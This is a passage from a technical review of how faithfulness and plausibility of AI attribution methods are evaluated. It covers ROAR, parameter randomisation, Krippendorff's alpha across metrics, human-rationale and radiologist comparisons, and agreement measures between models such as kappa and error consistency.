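The new network is trained on masked pictures, so they are no longer unlike its training data. Hooker and colleagues found that several popular methods did no better than choosing which pixels to remove at random. VarGrad, which uses the variance of the gradients from noisy copies of an image, and a version of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients did much better. Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, later found no substantial gain in faithfulness from SmoothGrad or VarGrad, though they used other tests.

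Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their comparison because it tests a different model from the one being explained. If the lender's deployed model reads only monthly income, a model retrained without that column can be just as accurate by using annual income. ROAR would then give the worst possible score to an explanation that correctly names monthly income. Gevaert and colleagues add that retraining doesn't guarantee that the network will ignore the masked areas, since their shape or location may reveal the class.

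ROAR's defenders can reply that it addresses a different question, namely which features carry information that a model of this type could use. Knowing this helps a biologist looking for genes that predict a drug response, but not an applicant asking about the model that rejected her application. ROAR also can't evaluate an individual map, because it produces a single accuracy figure for the whole data set.

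### Randomising the network

Parameter randomisation is a more modest test. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) proposed it as a way to catch methods that hardly depend on the model:

1. Compute an attribution map for the trained network.
2. Replace the parameters of one layer with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Continue layer by layer until nothing the network learned is left.
4. Compare the new maps with the original. If they are nearly the same, the method fails.

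An edge detector is certain to fail the test because it never uses the network. Adebayo and colleagues found that the plain gradient passed but guided backpropagation also failed. Guided backpropagation is a version of the gradient that sends back only positive signals, and people had liked its sharp pictures.

The result can depend on how we compare the maps. Suppose three pixels have brightness 10, 5 and 1, and their gradients are (1, −1, 1) in the trained network and (−1, 1, 1) after randomisation. Gradient times input gives (10, −5, 1) before randomisation and (−10, 5, 1) after. The rank correlation between them is −1, so the method passes. If we drop the signs, both sets of scores become (10, 5, 1), so the correlation is 1 and the method fails.

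Binder and colleagues (2023) showed that comparing absolute values unfairly penalises certain methods. One reasonable solution is to compare the maps in the form that users will see. A heat map of absolute values would look the same for the trained and the random network, so the failure is a real problem with that display, but users would notice the change if the map showed the signs.

Passing the test is weak evidence for a method, because one that returned new random numbers each time would also pass. The test can rule methods out, but it can't rank the ones that pass.

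### Images as raters

Faithfulness tests should give consistent results if they are to settle disputes between explanation methods. Tomsett and colleagues checked this with a network that sorts small colour photographs into ten classes. For each of 10,000 test images, they used a faithfulness metric to rank four attribution methods and an edge detector. They then calculated Krippendorff's alpha, with the images as raters, to measure how closely the rankings agreed across images.

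They varied the order in which they replaced the pixels, the number they replaced, and whether they used the average colour or random colours. The table gives some of the alphas.

| Test | Average colour, with edge detector | Random colours, with edge detector | Average colour, without | Random colours, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel at a time | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Highest-ranked first, 20 pixels | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
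| Highest-ranked first, 100 pixels | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Lowest-ranked first, 20 pixels | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Lowest-ranked first, 100 pixels | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

Tomsett and colleagues note that people often regard an alpha below 0.65 as unreliable, and even the best result, 0.48, is well below that. That result includes the edge detector, which is easy to tell from the other methods. A metric that always put the edge detector last and ordered the other four methods at random would have an alpha of 0.5, higher than anything in the table. Without the edge detector, the best alpha was 0.37.

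The choice of replacement colour also changed which method scored best. With the highest-ranked pixels removed first, gradient times input came top when the replacement was the average colour, and SHAP when it was random colours. With the lowest-ranked pixels removed first, the edge detector scored in the top two, even though it ignores the network.

Tomsett and colleagues offer an explanation for that result. An edge detector gives low scores to large areas of a single colour, and painting over part of a plain background removes little that the network needs. SHAP and gradient times input were at a disadvantage because they give some pixels negative scores. The test removed the most negative pixels first, which should raise the network's confidence, but on 59% of the images that confidence was already above 99% and could hardly rise. On the 1,600 images where confidence was 0.8 or lower,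 these methods did better than random.

The metrics also gave inconsistent scores to the same maps. For each attribution method, Tomsett and colleagues correlated the scores from two metrics across all the images. The correlation between the one-pixel test and the test that starts by removing the highest-ranked pixels ranged from 0.00 for SHAP to 0.34 for the plain gradient.

For SHAP, the scores from the two removal orders had a correlation of 0.77, which may mean that the two tests disagree. The scores measure the average drop in output, which should be large when the highest-ranked pixels go first and small when the lowest-ranked go first. If the correlation uses these scores as they are, SHAP tended to do well on one test for the same images on which it did badly on the other. The network's output may simply drop more on some images, whichever pixels are missing.

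These results come from one network and one data set, and Tomsett and colleagues present them as proof that such metrics can be unreliable, not that they always are.

### More data sets and more metrics

Gevaert and colleagues repeated the exercise with 14 attribution methods on eight image data sets, from handwritten digits to full-size photographs. Most metrics again had low alphas and correlated weakly with each other. Alphas were generally highest for the two data sets of small greyscale images. No group of metrics was the most consistent on every data set, so Gevaert and colleagues recommend a pilot study for each new use.

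They were less worried about the choice of replacement value. On ImageNet, versions of a metric that used the average colour, blurring or random colours had correlations of 0.54 to 0.92 with each other, which they took to mean that the versions are largely redundant. Tomsett and colleagues had found correlations of 0.57 to 0.77 between their two versions of the deletion test and considered this quite variable. Even a correlation near the top of that range doesn't guarantee that the same method comes first in both versions. SHAP, with a correlation of 0.77, and gradient times input, with 0.71, swapped places when the colour changed.

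Gevaert and colleagues also found that Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP, which highlight whole regions, did better on some metrics, while DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP, which score single pixels, did better on others. A developer who uses only one metric may therefore favour coarse or fine-grained maps without realising it.

*An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, 2023) later compared a larger set of 14 metrics on nine attribution methods and three dummy methods, such as random maps. Some metrics were so highly correlated that they may be redundant, and the results for the dummy methods showed limits in how well metrics rank methods.

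The largest of these comparisons is LATEC, a benchmark by Klein and colleagues with 17 attribution methods and 20 metrics. It covers photographs, medical scans and three-dimensional shapes, in 7,560 combinations. Eleven of the metrics measure faithfulness, six measure robustness (whether the map stays the same after small changes to the input) and three measure complexity (whether the map is concise).

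Klein and colleagues tested whether the metrics in a category gave each method ranks that varied less than random ranks would. On images, the metrics agreed by this test in a large majority of cases for KernelSHAP, Deep-SHAP and Expected Gradients (a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines). They agreed in only about 27% of cases for occlusion, gradient times input, DeepLIFT and Score-CAM (a relative of Grad-CAM). Random ranks would pass the test about 10% of the time, so the metrics agree little on these methods. But with only three to eleven metrics in a category, the test can easily miss moderate agreement.

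The three complexity metrics agreed almost perfectly, but Klein and colleagues think they were wrong. The metrics rated Grad-CAM and its relatives as especially complex, although these methods usually produce maps with one compact region. All three metrics treat each pixel separately, so they rate a few scattered pixels as less complex than a single patch. Metrics can therefore share a weakness, as explanation methods can.

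To make rankings less dependent on any one metric, Klein and colleagues rank the methods under every metric and report both the average rank and how much the ranks vary. Expected Gradients ranked highest overall. Reporting the variation is better than reporting only the average, but the average still depends on which metrics are included. If several are variants of the deletion test, that test is in effect counted several times.

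Many other metrics exist. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) searched the literature up to January 2025 and found 362 publications that proposed a metric or a variant of one. They sorted the metrics into 41 groups, of which 18 directly concern fidelity, their term for faithfulness. Seventy-five publications contributed to the group of metrics that remove features in order of their scores, ten to the group that retrain the model, and five to the group that randomise its parameters.

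Dembinsky and colleagues find no consensus on when to use which metric, and few metrics have a threshold for a good score. They recommend using several metrics and comparing the results with those for random explanations. They also warn that removing an important feature may not change the output if another feature is redundant with it, as with the loan penalty that either of two adverse factors can trigger. Their review classifies the metrics but doesn't test them, so it can't show which ones give consistent results.

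### Changing the model to raise alpha

Gomez and Mouchère suspected that the low alphas came partly from the models. If a network behaves erratically on masked images, a metric that relies on masking will give erratic rankings. They trained versions of ResNet-50, a large image network, on five data sets and calculated alpha for eight metrics and 12 attribution methods.

Training with masked pictures and the loss function that discourages overconfidence raised alpha by 0.07 on average. Adding adversarial pictures, which contain small changes designed to fool the network, brought the gain to 0.08. Adversarial pictures alone lowered alpha slightly. The effect varied widely between metrics, as three results for the car photographs show. Each compares normal training with training that used masked pictures and the new loss function.

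| Metric | Alpha, normal training | Alpha, modified training |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in confidence when the high-scoring regions are hidden | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Drop in confidence when only the high-scoring regions are visible | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Correlation between scores and the effect of unblurring one patch at a time | 0.53 | 0.42 |

The gain in the top row supports the idea that unfamiliar inputs cause some of the inconsistency. The losses are harder to explain this way, because the other two metrics also involve running the network on altered pictures.

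Benchmarks need fewer test images when rankings are more consistent. For Grad-CAM and similar methods, Gomez and Mouchère estimated that a benchmark needed 47% of their test images to identify the same winner with 95% probability after normal training, but only 29% after modified training.

But the modified network is a different model, so the objection to ROAR applies here too. A researcher comparing attribution methods in general can choose which networks to use, but an auditor has to examine the lender's model as it is, and benchmark results from a modified network may not apply to it.

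### What a low alpha rules out and a high alpha leaves open

Alpha is easier to interpret when a metric compares only two methods. If the better method wins on a proportion p of the images, alpha is (2p − 1)².

| Alpha | Share of images on which the better method wins |
|---|---|
| 0.04 | 60% |
| 0.37 | 80% |
| 0.65 | 90% |
| 0.88 | 97% |

When alpha is low, the method that wins overall can't be assumed to be the best one for each new image. At an alpha of 0.04, that assumption would be wrong 40% of the time according to the same metric. Gevaert and colleagues found that Deep-SHAP beat DeepLIFT on 60–80% of ImageNet images under most metrics, which corresponds to alphas of only 0.04 to 0.36. On handwritten digits, DeepLIFT won on most images under almost every metric.

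A low alpha doesn't rule out a real average difference between methods. If one method wins on 60% of images, it will win on most of the images in about 97% of random samples of 100. A developer who must choose one method for millions of predictions can reasonably use that result if the metric measures something relevant.

A low alpha also doesn't prove that a metric is bad, because the best method may differ from one image's prediction to another's. In the three-feature model, occlusion and Shapley values disagree at (1, 1, 1) but both give (0, 0, 2) at (1, 0, 1), where x₂ is off. A sound metric could score one method higher on the first input but would have to score them equally on the second.

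Researchers can repeat a randomised test on the same image to separate real variation from noise. Gevaert and colleagues did this 100 times on each of 256 images, using a metric that masks random sets of pixels and correlates the drop in output with the total score of the masked pixels. On large photographs, masking whole segments instead of single pixels made the results much less noisy and raised alpha. At least part of the original inconsistency therefore came from the measurement.

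*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* reports some high alphas for a test that masks nothing. The test joins four photographs, two of which show the class being explained, into a mosaic and measures what share of the positive scores falls on those two. An uninformative map would score about 0.5. With ResNet-50, alpha was 0.88 for mosaics of cats and sports cars and 0.71 for mosaics from all 1,000 ImageNet classes. With VGG11, a smaller network, it stayed below 0.6.

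These figures show that the test ranks methods consistently on ResNet-50, but not that the ranking is right. A metric that always ranked methods alphabetically would have an alpha of 1. According to the paper itself, a single-pixel explanation could get a perfect score and help no one. The test also assumes that the network's evidence for a class comes from the photographs of that class, which is doubtful for similar classes such as two breeds of mountain dog.

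Other scores from the same mosaics, such as the negative share of the attribution on the other two photographs, mostly had higher alphas but usually ranked the methods differently. Scores can therefore be consistent from image to image and still conflict with one another, and alpha gives no reason to prefer any of them. Choosing between them requires either a clear idea of what the explanation is for or a model whose correct attributions are known.

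## The view that human judgement should set the standard

One common view is that explanations are for people, so a good one gives the reasons a competent person would give. A radiologist who finds a tumour can point to it on the scan, and on this view, if a model makes the same diagnosis, its heat map should highlight the same spot.

People can check a model this way without knowing how it works. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* says heat maps could help physicians see whether a model focuses on the areas they would examine or on irrelevant ones. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) accepts part of the case, granting that explanation has a social and communicative role, but denies that a plausible explanation shows what produced a decision.

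### Comparing attributions with human rationales

A human rationale is the set of words or image regions that a person marks as reasons for an answer. Researchers compare attributions with rationales roughly as follows:

1. Several annotators mark the parts of each text or image that support the correct answer.
2. The researchers combine the marks, for instance by keeping the words that at least half of the annotators chose.
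3. They cut the attribution to its top k words, or to the pixels above some threshold.
4. They calculate how well the two selections match, using overlap, F1 or kappa.
5. They calculate how well the annotators agree with one another, as a reference point.

F1 combines precision (the share of the attribution's words that people also marked) with recall (the share of people's marked words that are in the attribution). Suppose people mark four words in a 20-word sentence and the attribution's top four include three of them. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.75, and kappa is 0.69. If the attribution's top eight words include all four, recall rises to 1 but precision falls to 0.5, and F1 drops to 0.67 and kappa to 0.55.

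The choice of k therefore affects how human-like a method seems. Kamp and colleagues found that LIME and Partition SHAP matched people better than the gradient methods did, and that the gradient methods needed longer lists to reach a similar level. Earlier studies disagreed about which methods match people best, and Kamp and colleagues warn against generalising across models, data sets and tasks.

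### Rationales from people and from language models

Large language models can also produce their own rationales when a user asks which words support their answer. In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle compared such rationales with human ones for four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. They preferred kappa to F1 because F1 rewards chance overlap. For example, two random selections that each cover half of a text have an average F1 of about 0.5 but an average kappa of 0.

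The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, looked for signs of forced labour in news articles, and judged claims about climate change against statements from Wikipedia.

| Task | Kappa between models and people |
|---|---|
| English film reviews | Mostly 0.4–0.6 |
| Forced labour: excessive overtime | 0.21–0.48 |
| Forced labour: physical and sexual violence | 0.27–0.41 |
| Forced labour: abusive working and living conditions | 0.19–0.27 |
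| Forced labour: abuse of vulnerability | 0.12–0.17 |
| Climate claims | 0.12–0.24 |

The film reviews averaged 21 tokens and usually contained obvious keywords such as "funny" or "dull". The news articles averaged 945 tokens, and those about overtime often contain words like "hours", but a worker's vulnerability can be implicit.

The climate scores look poor, but the three annotators for that task had an average kappa of only 0.36 with one another, and a model can hardly match a standard that people don't share. Comparing the best model's 0.24 with that 0.36 still understates how far the model falls short, because Brandl and Eberle compared the models with the annotators' combined marks, which should contain less individual noise than one annotator's marks.

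For forced labour, disagreement between annotators is a less likely explanation for the low scores. Two people independently marked the same 100 articles, and their selections had a Jaccard index of 0.73. If each marked about a tenth of the text, that corresponds to a kappa of about 0.83, far higher than any model's. However, the 0.73 covers 11 indicators of forced labour, so agreement on the four in the table may have been different.

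These comparisons also leave out most of the cases where a user would want to catch bad reasoning, because Brandl and Eberle scored rationales only for correct answers.

### How attribution methods did in the same study

Brandl and Eberle compared LRP and gradient times input with the rationales by masking words and measuring how quickly the model lost its preference for the correct answer. LRP did better than gradient times input, but the models' own rationales produced the steepest early drop. They didn't calculate kappa between people and attribution methods.

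The rationales had a large advantage in this test. A rationale only marks each word as in or out, so the researchers had to choose an order in which to mask the words. They did this by testing which masked words would reduce the model's preference most, whereas the attribution methods ranked the words without such trials. When the researchers masked the models' chosen words in random order, the effect was weaker and the steep drop disappeared. The rationales therefore contained some influential words, but the test doesn't show that the models can identify influential words better than LRP. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) cites an experiment by Fayyaz and colleagues with the opposite result, in which attributions were both more faithful than prompted self-explanations and closer to human rationales.

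LRP often gave its highest scores to items that no annotator would select, such as dates, the names of news agencies and the marker for the start of the text. A high score for this marker may be faithful, because the models use such markers in their internal processing. Tan and colleagues had the same problem and excluded these markers when they scaled the colours of their heat maps. This makes a map easier to read, but its colours no longer show how much the output depended on the markers.

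### Radiologists and heat maps

Medical imaging offers a stricter human standard, because experts can outline a disease on the image. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) tested seven attribution methods on ten findings. Two radiologists outlined the reference regions, and a separate group outlined the same findings, so the second group's score against the reference shows how well experts agree.

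Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but its average overlap with the reference regions was 26.6% lower than the second group's. Its hit rate (how often the highest point of the map falls inside the reference region) was 29.4% lower. Grad-CAM had more overlap than the radiologists on two findings, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), which suggests that experts also differ over where such areas begin and end.

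The networks were very good at detecting medical devices on the X-rays, with an AUROC of 0.969. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. But the peak of the Grad-CAM map fell on the device only 36% of the time. Either the map did not show what the network relied on, or the network relied on other signs that a device was present. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether the model or the method is responsible for a poor match.

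In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) reused this benchmark with newly trained networks. Grad-CAM's hit rate was 57.5% for a convolutional network and 38.1% for a transformer, while radiologists' hit rate was 88.8%.

They then tested whether correct predictions had more plausible maps, which matters more to a doctor. For each finding a network reported, they measured how strongly the map's scores were concentrated on the chest. With the convolutional network, a correct finding had a more concentrated map than a wrong one 48% of the time at the hospital that supplied the training data, 49% at Stanford and 62% at two hospitals in Hanoi. The network's confidence was a better guide at all three sites, and was higher for the correct finding 61–69% of the time. Adding the map to a confidence-based check improved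 error detection by no more than 1.1 percentage points for either network, and made it worse in Hanoi for the convolutional one.

Chapagai and colleagues conclude that a heat map that looks right should not reassure anyone. Their measure is coarse, though, because a map's highlights can fall inside the chest but on the wrong part of it. A radiologist might notice that error, but Chapagai and colleagues didn't test how radiologists would use the maps.

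### What discussion between annotators can repair

People can also judge an explanation directly, without marking their own reasons first. In Tan and colleagues' study of language-model failures, two of the researchers independently judged whether the cause of each failure was visible in the heat map over the prompt, only in a graph that traced the scores through the network's layers, or in neither. They then discussed their disagreements and clarified the categories, a step called calibration.

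| Benchmark | Stage | Cases | Agreement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Before discussion | 21 | 71.4% | 50–86% |
| Mathematics | Before discussion | 16 | 50.0% | 28–72% |
| Coding | Before discussion | 19 | 47.4% | 27–68% |
| Coding | After discussion | 34 | 88.2% | 73–95% |

The 71.4% and 88.2% figures come from different benchmarks, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of the discussion. On coding, the only benchmark with figures for both stages, agreement rose from 47.4% to 88.2%. The annotators judged 19 coding cases before the discussion and 34 after it. Together these match the benchmark's total of about 53 usable failures, so the annotators probably judged new cases after the discussion instead of revising their old answers. That would make the improvement more convincing.

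These percentages are not corrected for chance agreement. In a set of 57 failures from the three benchmarks, the heat map alone was enough in 34, or about 60%. If both annotators chose that category 60% of the time and each of the other two 20% of the time, they would agree on 44% of cases by chance. On that assumption, kappa on coding rose from 0.06 to 0.79.

People can resolve differences in how they apply a category by discussing them. Suppose a model writes a comma despite an instruction not to. Two annotators may both see that the word "commas" has a low attribution score but disagree about how low the score must be to count as the cause of the mistake. They can agree on a cut-off and apply it consistently to new cases.

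Some disagreements can't be resolved this way. Brandl and Eberle used a climate claim that the polar bear population has been growing, with no period or region given, and one of the Wikipedia statements mentioned bears but not polar bears. Annotators could agree to count such statements as evidence, which would raise their kappa, but they still wouldn't know which bears the statement was about.

Discussion also adds no information about the model, so two people can agree on every case while sharing a wrong idea of why it failed. Tan and colleagues' masking test is better evidence about why the model failed, because it showed that the highest-scoring tokens did affect the model's choice. The agreement may also not extend beyond the two people who talked. Researchers could check this by giving the written definitions to someone who wasn't part of the discussion and having that person judge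 new cases.

### When a faithful explanation should look wrong

Human judgement is least suitable as a standard when a model relies on a spurious cue, one that happens to accompany the right answer in the training data. An example is the newsgroup classifier that used the word "Posting" to recognise messages about atheism. Suppose it relies on the header words "Posting", "Host" and "Re" in a 20-word message, and annotators mark three other words that concern religion. An explanation that correctly highlights the three header words has a kappa of −0.18 with the annotators, while one that always highlights words about religion has a kappa of 1 despite being wrong about the model.

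| | Faithful explanation | Explanation that always highlights sensible words |
|---|---|---|
| Model relies on sensible words | High agreement with people | High agreement with people |
| Model relies on a spurious cue | Low agreement with people | High agreement with people |

Low agreement with people suggests a fault in the model if we already know that the explanation is faithful, and a fault in the explanation if we already know that the model uses sensible reasons. When we know neither, as with the medical devices, we can't tell from the score which is at fault. We have to test the model, for instance by deleting "Posting" and running the model again.

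High agreement has the same weakness. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), an audit of heat maps for mammograms, calls localisation a weak proxy for explanation quality, because a map can mark the lesion while the classifier relies on something else. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) cites Lipton's warning that optimising explanations for plausibility can hide a model's flawed reasoning. Choosing the attribution method with the highest kappa is a mild form of this optimisation.

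Human judgement can still help find suspicious cases. Clinicians reviewed 100 heat maps for *PulmoX-Net*, a model that classifies chest X-rays, and gave them an average plausibility score of 4.39 out of 5. They saw attention to image artefacts in 9% of the maps. All 100 predictions were correct, so checking accuracy alone wouldn't have picked out these cases. Covering the artefacts and running the model again would show whether it relied on them.

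Human rationales may not be faithful to the reasoning of the people who give them. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* cites experiments in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly switched. For some of the film reviews in Brandl and Eberle's study, annotators received the correct answer and marked the words that supported it, so their marks don't record how anyone reached that answer.

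### Explanations that people can use

Defenders of human judgement can reply that a faithful explanation is of little use if people can't understand or believe it. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists assessed heat maps for a muscle disease, and none agreed that the maps were specific. Such a map could describe the model accurately and still give a doctor nothing to act on. Since practitioners often choose explanations by intuition, they may also ignore an accurate one that looks odd.

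Some evidence suggests that plausible maps help. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, the heat maps had an average overlap of 0.72 with regions that radiologists had marked. Three radiologists read 912 images without the maps and then again with them. With the maps, their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster. But they had already seen every image once before they saw the maps. The maps also showed where the model had found something suspicious, and an arrow might have helped as much. The experiment is therefore better evidence for showing radiologists what the model found than for using the maps to explain the model.

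The reply is strongest on presentation. A lender can combine monthly and annual income into one reason called "income", limit the letter to a few reasons and test the wording on applicants without misdescribing the model. But choosing reasons because they are plausible can mislead applicants. If the model refused an applicant because of a factor that seems absurd, a letter giving a more sensible reason would be easier for her to accept, but it would hide the weakest point of the decision.

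## What agreement between models shows about a model

Researchers have also measured agreement between different models trained on the same data. If a neural network makes nearly the same predictions as a logistic regression, whose coefficients anyone can read, we might conclude that the two work in a similar way. We could then learn something about the network from the regression.

### ALICE: comparing models as features are removed

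Anasashvili and Jeleskovic designed ALICE to give this kind of insight. It runs backward elimination on two models separately. At each stage, it produces one version of each model for every feature that could be dropped next. It ranks each model's versions by F1 score and computes Cohen's kappa between the predictions of the two models' best versions, then between those of their second-best versions, and so on.

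They tested ALICE on 7,032 customers of a telephone company, using 22 features such as contract type and monthly charges to predict who would leave. The models were a neural network, a logistic regression and a random forest of 100 trees. The table shows kappa for each pair of models, using the best version of each.

| Features left in each model | Network and regression | Network and forest | Regression and forest |
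|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.846 | 0.796 | 0.791 |
| 16 | 0.879 | 0.765 | 0.750 |
| 9 | 0.810 | 0.736 | 0.741 |
| 8 | 0.761 | 0.722 | 0.770 |
| 5 | 0.684 | 0.711 | 0.704 |
| 1 | 0.453 | 0.470 | 0.540 |

Kappa between the network and the regression stayed above 0.80 until fewer than nine features remained. Anasashvili and Jeleskovic suggest that these two models agree best because both end in the same S-shaped function and learn by gradient-based optimisation, though they admit this is close to speculation.

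The experiment does not measure kappa between two training runs of the same network, which would help to test the idea. If two such runs had a kappa of about 0.85, the regression would agree with the network as closely as two runs of the network agree with each other. Some of the paper's results suggest that runs differ. The network was used in two of the three experiments and dropped its features in a different order each time, while the regression dropped the same features in the same order. With 12 features left, the network's two runs had eight features in common, while the first run had nine in common with the regression.

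### Agreement that accuracy makes unavoidable

Some agreement between models follows from their accuracy alone. Suppose two classifiers choose between two classes, and each is right in 80% of cases. They disagree most when they never make a mistake on the same case, and even then they agree on 60% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are right in 64% of cases and both are wrong in 4%, so they agree on 68%.

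If the classes are equally common and each classifier predicts them equally often, Pₑ is 0.5 and kappa is (0.68 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.36. For accuracies a and b, the general result under these conditions is

κ = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

Even when their errors are unrelated, two classifiers that are each 95% accurate have a kappa of 0.81, which is "almost perfect" agreement on Landis and Koch's scale.

Kappa doesn't correct for this because its chance level is the agreement expected from raters whose answers don't depend on the case. That is reasonable for clinicians, whose agreement is reassuring partly because it suggests that both got the diagnosis right. But we already know how accurate the models are, and we want to know whether they are similar in any other way.

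Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed error consistency to answer this question. It has the same form as kappa but compares whether the classifiers are right or wrong:

error consistency = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp), where c_exp = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Here c_obs is the share of cases that both classifiers get right or both get wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their errors were independent. The two measures compare as follows for two classifiers that are each 80% accurate, with balanced classes and predictions.

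| Agreement | Cohen's kappa | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | −0.25 |
| 68% | 0.36 | 0 |
| 84% | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

Geirhos and colleagues used the measure to compare image networks with people. Networks with different designs made similar mistakes, but their consistency with people was only a little above chance.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) adapts the measure for questions with more than two possible answers. If two language models choose different wrong answers, the original measure counts them as consistent because both are wrong. The new version counts this as a disagreement, and also uses the probabilities each model gives to the answers.

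Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, added confidence intervals to error consistency and related the measure to copying. We would expect an error consistency of 0.5 if one classifier copied the other's answer half the time and otherwise answered independently with the same accuracy.

Accuracy alone can't explain the agreement in the churn experiment. Anasashvili and Jeleskovic report F1 scores of 0.620 for the network and 0.634 for the regression, but not their accuracy. If a quarter of the customers left and each model had precision and recall of 0.63, each would be about 81.5% accurate. Independent errors within each class would then produce a kappa of about 0.26, far below the actual 0.846. Under the same assumptions, the actual kappa implies an error consistency of about 0.81, so the two models must have made mostly the same mistakes.

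Models can make the same mistakes without working alike, though. If a customer leaves because she is moving abroad, and nothing in the table shows it, any good model would predict that she stays. If even the best possible rule is wrong about 18% of customers, two models that both come close to that rule will share most of their errors, even if they work differently. High error consistency may therefore reflect the limits of the data. It can also come from a shared bias, since two classifiers that predict "stays" for everyone have an error consistency of 1.

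### Similar predictions from different features

ALICE's own results show that models can agree on predictions while using different features. The network and the regression dropped different features from the first round on. The kappa for features in the table treats the two models as raters that sort the 22 features into "kept" and "dropped".

| Features left in each model | Features in common | Kappa for features | Kappa for predictions |
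|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 13 | 0.31 | 0.879 |
| 12 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.810 |
| 9 | 6 | 0.44 | 0.810 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.22 | 0.684 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.10 | 0.458 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.453 |

The predictions agreed best with 16 features left, when the two sets of features overlapped only slightly more than random sets would. With two features left, the network used the customer's months with the company and monthly charges, while the regression used total charges and contract type. These sets have no column in common, but total charges are roughly the monthly charge multiplied by the number of months, so the two sets share some information.

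Agreement also fell without the models' predictions getting worse. With five features, the network's F1 score was 0.628 and the regression's was 0.635, slightly higher than with all 22. The models probably agreed less because they now had different information about each customer. ALICE can't separate this effect from the effect of using two types of model, because it drops features separately for each model. Giving both models the same subset at every stage would separate the two effects.

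Anasashvili and Jeleskovic suggest that users weigh the features that give a black box its best predictions against those that make it agree best with a readable model. This could help someone decide whether to replace the network with the regression. If the two make nearly the same predictions with equal accuracy, the lender or telephone company loses little by using the regression. But someone who keeps the network can't use the regression's coefficients to explain it, because models can make identical predictions on all the available data and still use different columns, as in the earlier example of the three models that used monthly income, annual income or their average.

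### The same decision with different attributions

In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) tested whether models that make the same decision have similar explanations. Thackshanaramana trained five models on each of 24 data sets, using three random seeds. Four of the models were built from decision trees (XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and a random forest), and the fifth was a logistic regression. On average, all five predicted the same class for 68.3% of test cases. For these cases, Thackshanaramana calculated the Spearman correlation between the SHAP scores of each pair of models, which gave 93,510 comparisons.

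The average correlation was 0.676 between two tree models and 0.415 between a tree model and the regression. Overall, 35.4% of comparisons had a correlation below 0.5. Thackshanaramana calls this the "Explanation Lottery", because the explanation a person receives depends on which of several suitable models an institution happened to choose.

On COMPAS, for instance, among defendants whom both models predicted to be high-risk, prior convictions had the largest share of the attribution under XGBoost (38%), while age had the largest share under the regression (42%). In the paper's worked example, the two models have the same top two features in opposite orders, so their explanations are more similar than the different top features suggest.

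The differences were larger on census data used to predict income. The main features were marital status, relationship and occupation for XGBoost, and years of education, sex and age for the regression. Thackshanaramana points out that an audit for sex discrimination would flag only the regression. But the relationship column records whether someone is a husband or a wife, so it may have given XGBoost information about sex that an auditor who checked only the "sex" column could miss.

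In the study, "prediction-equivalent" models only have to predict the same class for the case in question. Suppose one lender's model refuses anyone with high utilization and another refuses anyone with a past delinquency. Both refuse an applicant who has both problems, but a good attribution method should explain the two refusals differently, because the models compute different functions and would disagree about an applicant with only one of the problems.

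If two models give the same output for every input, an exact method that uses only outputs must give them the same explanation. This is a problem for the paper's theorem, which states that the gap between tree and linear models persists with more data if the true relationship includes interactions. One step of the proof is that two tree models whose predictions converge must also have converging SHAP values, because the values depend only on the function from inputs to outputs. The same argument would apply to a tree model and a linear one. The gap can therefore persist only if the two models' scores continue to differ somewhere, even if they predict the same classes.

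Part of the measured gap may also come from the explanation software. Thackshanaramana used TreeSHAP for the tree models and KernelSHAP, with 1,000 samples, for the regression. Sampling noise was small, but the two programs can use different value functions. Such a difference would reduce the correlation between a tree model and the regression without affecting the correlation between two tree models.

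Thackshanaramana repeated the comparison on five data sets, using LIME for every model. The average correlation was 0.658 between tree models and 0.580 between tree models and the regression, a gap of 0.078, compared with 0.261 in the main study. Thackshanaramana attributes the smaller gap to LIME's linear approximations, which make different models look more alike. Using KernelSHAP for all five models would show how much of the original gap came from the software.

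### Is the type of model the cause?

Thackshanaramana regards the result of another experiment as central. It compared XGBoost with the regression on 20 data sets, using the same training and test data for every model. The average correlation was 0.369. Two XGBoost models with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000, so Thackshanaramana concludes that random variation in training explains none of the gap.

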